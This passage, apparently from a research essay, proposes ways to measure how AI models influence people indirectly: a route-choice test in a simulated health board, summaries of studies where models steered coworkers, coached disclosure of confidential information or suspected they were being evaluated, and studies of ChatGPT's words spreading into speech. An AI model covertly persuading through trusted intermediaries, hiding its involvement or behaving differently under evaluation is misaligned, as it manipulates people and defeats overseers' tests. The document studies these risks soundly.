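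Moore and colleagues did not try to model trust between people. Their belief network could help estimate how far two facts about wood smoke would shift a patient's views, but not how much it matters that her own doctor mentioned them. Researchers would need results from relay experiments to check a simulation of the whole chain. They could give simulated doctors and patients the same starting views as real pairs, then see whether the simulation predicts the patients' final views better than assuming that the patients' views never changed.

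### Letting a model choose its route

Simulation is better suited to studying propensity, because propensity concerns the AI's own behaviour. A model in a simulated organisation could try to influence a decision maker directly or through someone the decision maker trusts. No known evaluation gives models this choice under controlled conditions, so this test is a proposal.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) already provides a simulated setting. It gave AI agents a working day in simulated organisations with 482 coworkers in total, all played by language models. Each coworker had their own role, authority and goals. Coworkers acted only when the agent contacted them or changed something that reached them, or when the script required it, so researchers could trace each coworker's actions to a cause.

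A route-choice test could be set in a health board whose chair must decide how to measure wood smoke. The model works as an analyst and is assigned a preference for the yearly average. It can write to the chair, to a doctor the chair trusts, or to an equally knowledgeable doctor the chair trusts less. Evaluators record whom it approaches first, whether it asks that person to speak to the chair, and whether it asks them not to mention its involvement. They then change one condition at a time.

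| Condition | What changes | What the model's choice could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The chair stops reading the model's messages | Whether it uses a doctor only when it has no direct route |
| Disclosure | The model's messages to the chair carry an AI label, but a doctor needn't mention the AI | Whether it uses a doctor to avoid the label |
| Trust | The chair now trusts the second doctor more | Whether it chooses a doctor for influence or for some other reason |

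Suppose the model first approaches the trusted doctor in 20 of 100 runs without a label and in 50 of 100 with one. It might be hiding its role, or it might have taken the label as a hint that the chair prefers human advice. To help tell these apart, evaluators could require the doctors to disclose the AI's involvement too. If the number fell back to 20, hiding would be the better explanation. Evaluators should also run the test without a lean, because consulting a knowledgeable colleague is usually good practice.

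Some published work comes close to this. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked models to improve a company's funding email after the models had seen evidence that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance. One model, Kimi K2.5, raised the problem in 88% of runs when the email was going to the board, 23% when it was going to a regulator and 11% when it was going to landlords. However, the researchers, not the models, chose the recipients. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe simulations in which models steered a human coworker or coached someone to disclose confidential information. They found these cases by searching for failures, so the cases don't show how often a model would choose to act through a person rather than directly.

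A result from one health board might not apply anywhere else. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six models by how often they manipulated others in several settings, such as bargaining, debates and sales. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, so a model's rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in another. The test would therefore need a newsroom, a company and a ministry as well as a health board. Models may also behave differently if they realise they are being tested. In 12 of 20 runs of one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation.

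### Words that people picked up from ChatGPT

With traces in human speech, unlike in simulated networks, the speakers are real and nobody arranged their conversations, but researchers have to work out afterwards where the words came from.

The largest study so far is *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The team had GPT models edit human texts and noted which words the models added most often. "Delve" was near the top. They then searched for these words in 737,083 hours of podcasts, using software to exclude episodes that sounded scripted, since a script could contain AI-written text.

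To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted average of the use of other words that ChatGPT doesn't favour. This average had closely followed the use of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than the synthetic control predicted (95% confidence interval: 22 to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common. When the researchers repeated the analysis as though ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, they found no such rise.

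Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each of several objects, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 3% of participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

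The experiment shows that people can adopt an AI's wording and repeat it minutes later without realising. This is evidence about adoption and passing on, but only of words, since a doctor can pick up "delve" from a chatbot and still oppose the stove ban. The podcasts can't show whether a speaker got the word from ChatGPT, from an article it had edited or from a colleague, and only the colleague would resemble an intermediary.

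Other studies find similar but less consistent patterns. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) examined 22 million words from unscripted podcasts. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and 6 less common, while their synonyms showed no overall trend. The study leaves open whether AI was the cause. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that such words became more common in news writing in 26 languages and less common in 8. But journalists may have pasted in AI-written sentences, so news writing is weaker evidence than speech that people's own word choices have changed.

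### Matching arguments

Researchers could look for a model's arguments in the same way, although no known study has done so. They would ask a model about the stove ban hundreds of times and list the claims, examples and figures it used. Then they would break letters to the health board, local news reports and radio interviews into separate claims and count how many match the list. Texts from before the model's release would show how often people made the same points without it.

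A match is informative only if people rarely make the argument on their own. Suppose 10% of the doctors who write to the board have used the model. Of these, 80% mention asthma, but so do 70% of the others. A letter that mentions asthma then has an 11% chance of coming from a user, barely above the original 10%. Now suppose that 30% of users compare one stove to a number of lorries, and only 2% of the others do. A letter with that comparison has a 63% chance of coming from a user. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because researchers would need to know who had used the model.

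Even a rare match can be misleading. The doctor and the model may both have taken the lorry comparison from the same source, such as a health agency's report, or a campaign leaflet that was in the model's training data and in the doctor's waiting room. Or the doctor's own earlier articles may have been in the training data, in which case he influenced the model. And careful readers of the same studies will often reach the same conclusion for the same reasons, so if the evidence for the ban is good, we should expect a good model and a good doctor to agree.

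Mistakes are better markers of AI influence than sound arguments. If a model often gives the wrong year for a study and the same wrong year appears in a doctor's letter, the doctor probably didn't arrive at it independently, though both could have copied it from another source. Mistakes are less useful as markers when a model argues carefully for a defensible option, because there are few to find.

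Matching would also miss much real influence. People drop most of an argument when they retell it, and they may avoid anything they recognise as typical of AI. "Delve" eventually became less common on science and technology podcasts than the synthetic control predicted, after people began discussing it as a sign of AI writing.

### Releasing a model in stages

The decline of "delve" also shows why timing alone is weak evidence. It began around when OpenAI made a newer model, GPT-4o, available for free, and later models used the word less. People may have stopped saying it because they saw it less often, because they were embarrassed, or both. Everyone got the new model at about the same time, so there was no comparison group.

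A staggered release would provide a comparison group. Suppose a developer changes which measure of wood smoke its model recommends, and the northern half of a country gets the new version two months before the southern half. During those months, the share of letters that use the new measure rises from 10% to 18% in the north and from 10% to 13% in the south. The estimated effect of the release is the difference between the two increases, 5 percentage points. A national news story about smoke could explain the rise in the south, but it would explain the larger rise in the north only if northerners reacted more strongly to the story. That becomes less plausible if the south catches up after getting the new version.

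Releasing in more stages makes coincidence less likely. With six regions in a random order, unrelated changes would follow the order of release only once in 720 times. The order should be random because a company might otherwise start with the regions where people are most enthusiastic about AI, and their opinions may already be changing faster.

Governments have occasionally created a similar comparison by accident. Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and *Beyond Code* (2025) compared the work of software developers in Italy with that of developers in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. But *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that a drop in Italian users' output was short-lived, apparently because they found ways around the block. Such workarounds would make the effect of a staggered release look smaller, as would conversations between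 northern and southern doctors.

A staggered release by itself measures direct and indirect persuasion together. To separate them, researchers would need to survey people who don't use the model and compare those in the north with those in the south. But the new version could make some people start or stop using the model, so researchers should identify the non-users before the first release.
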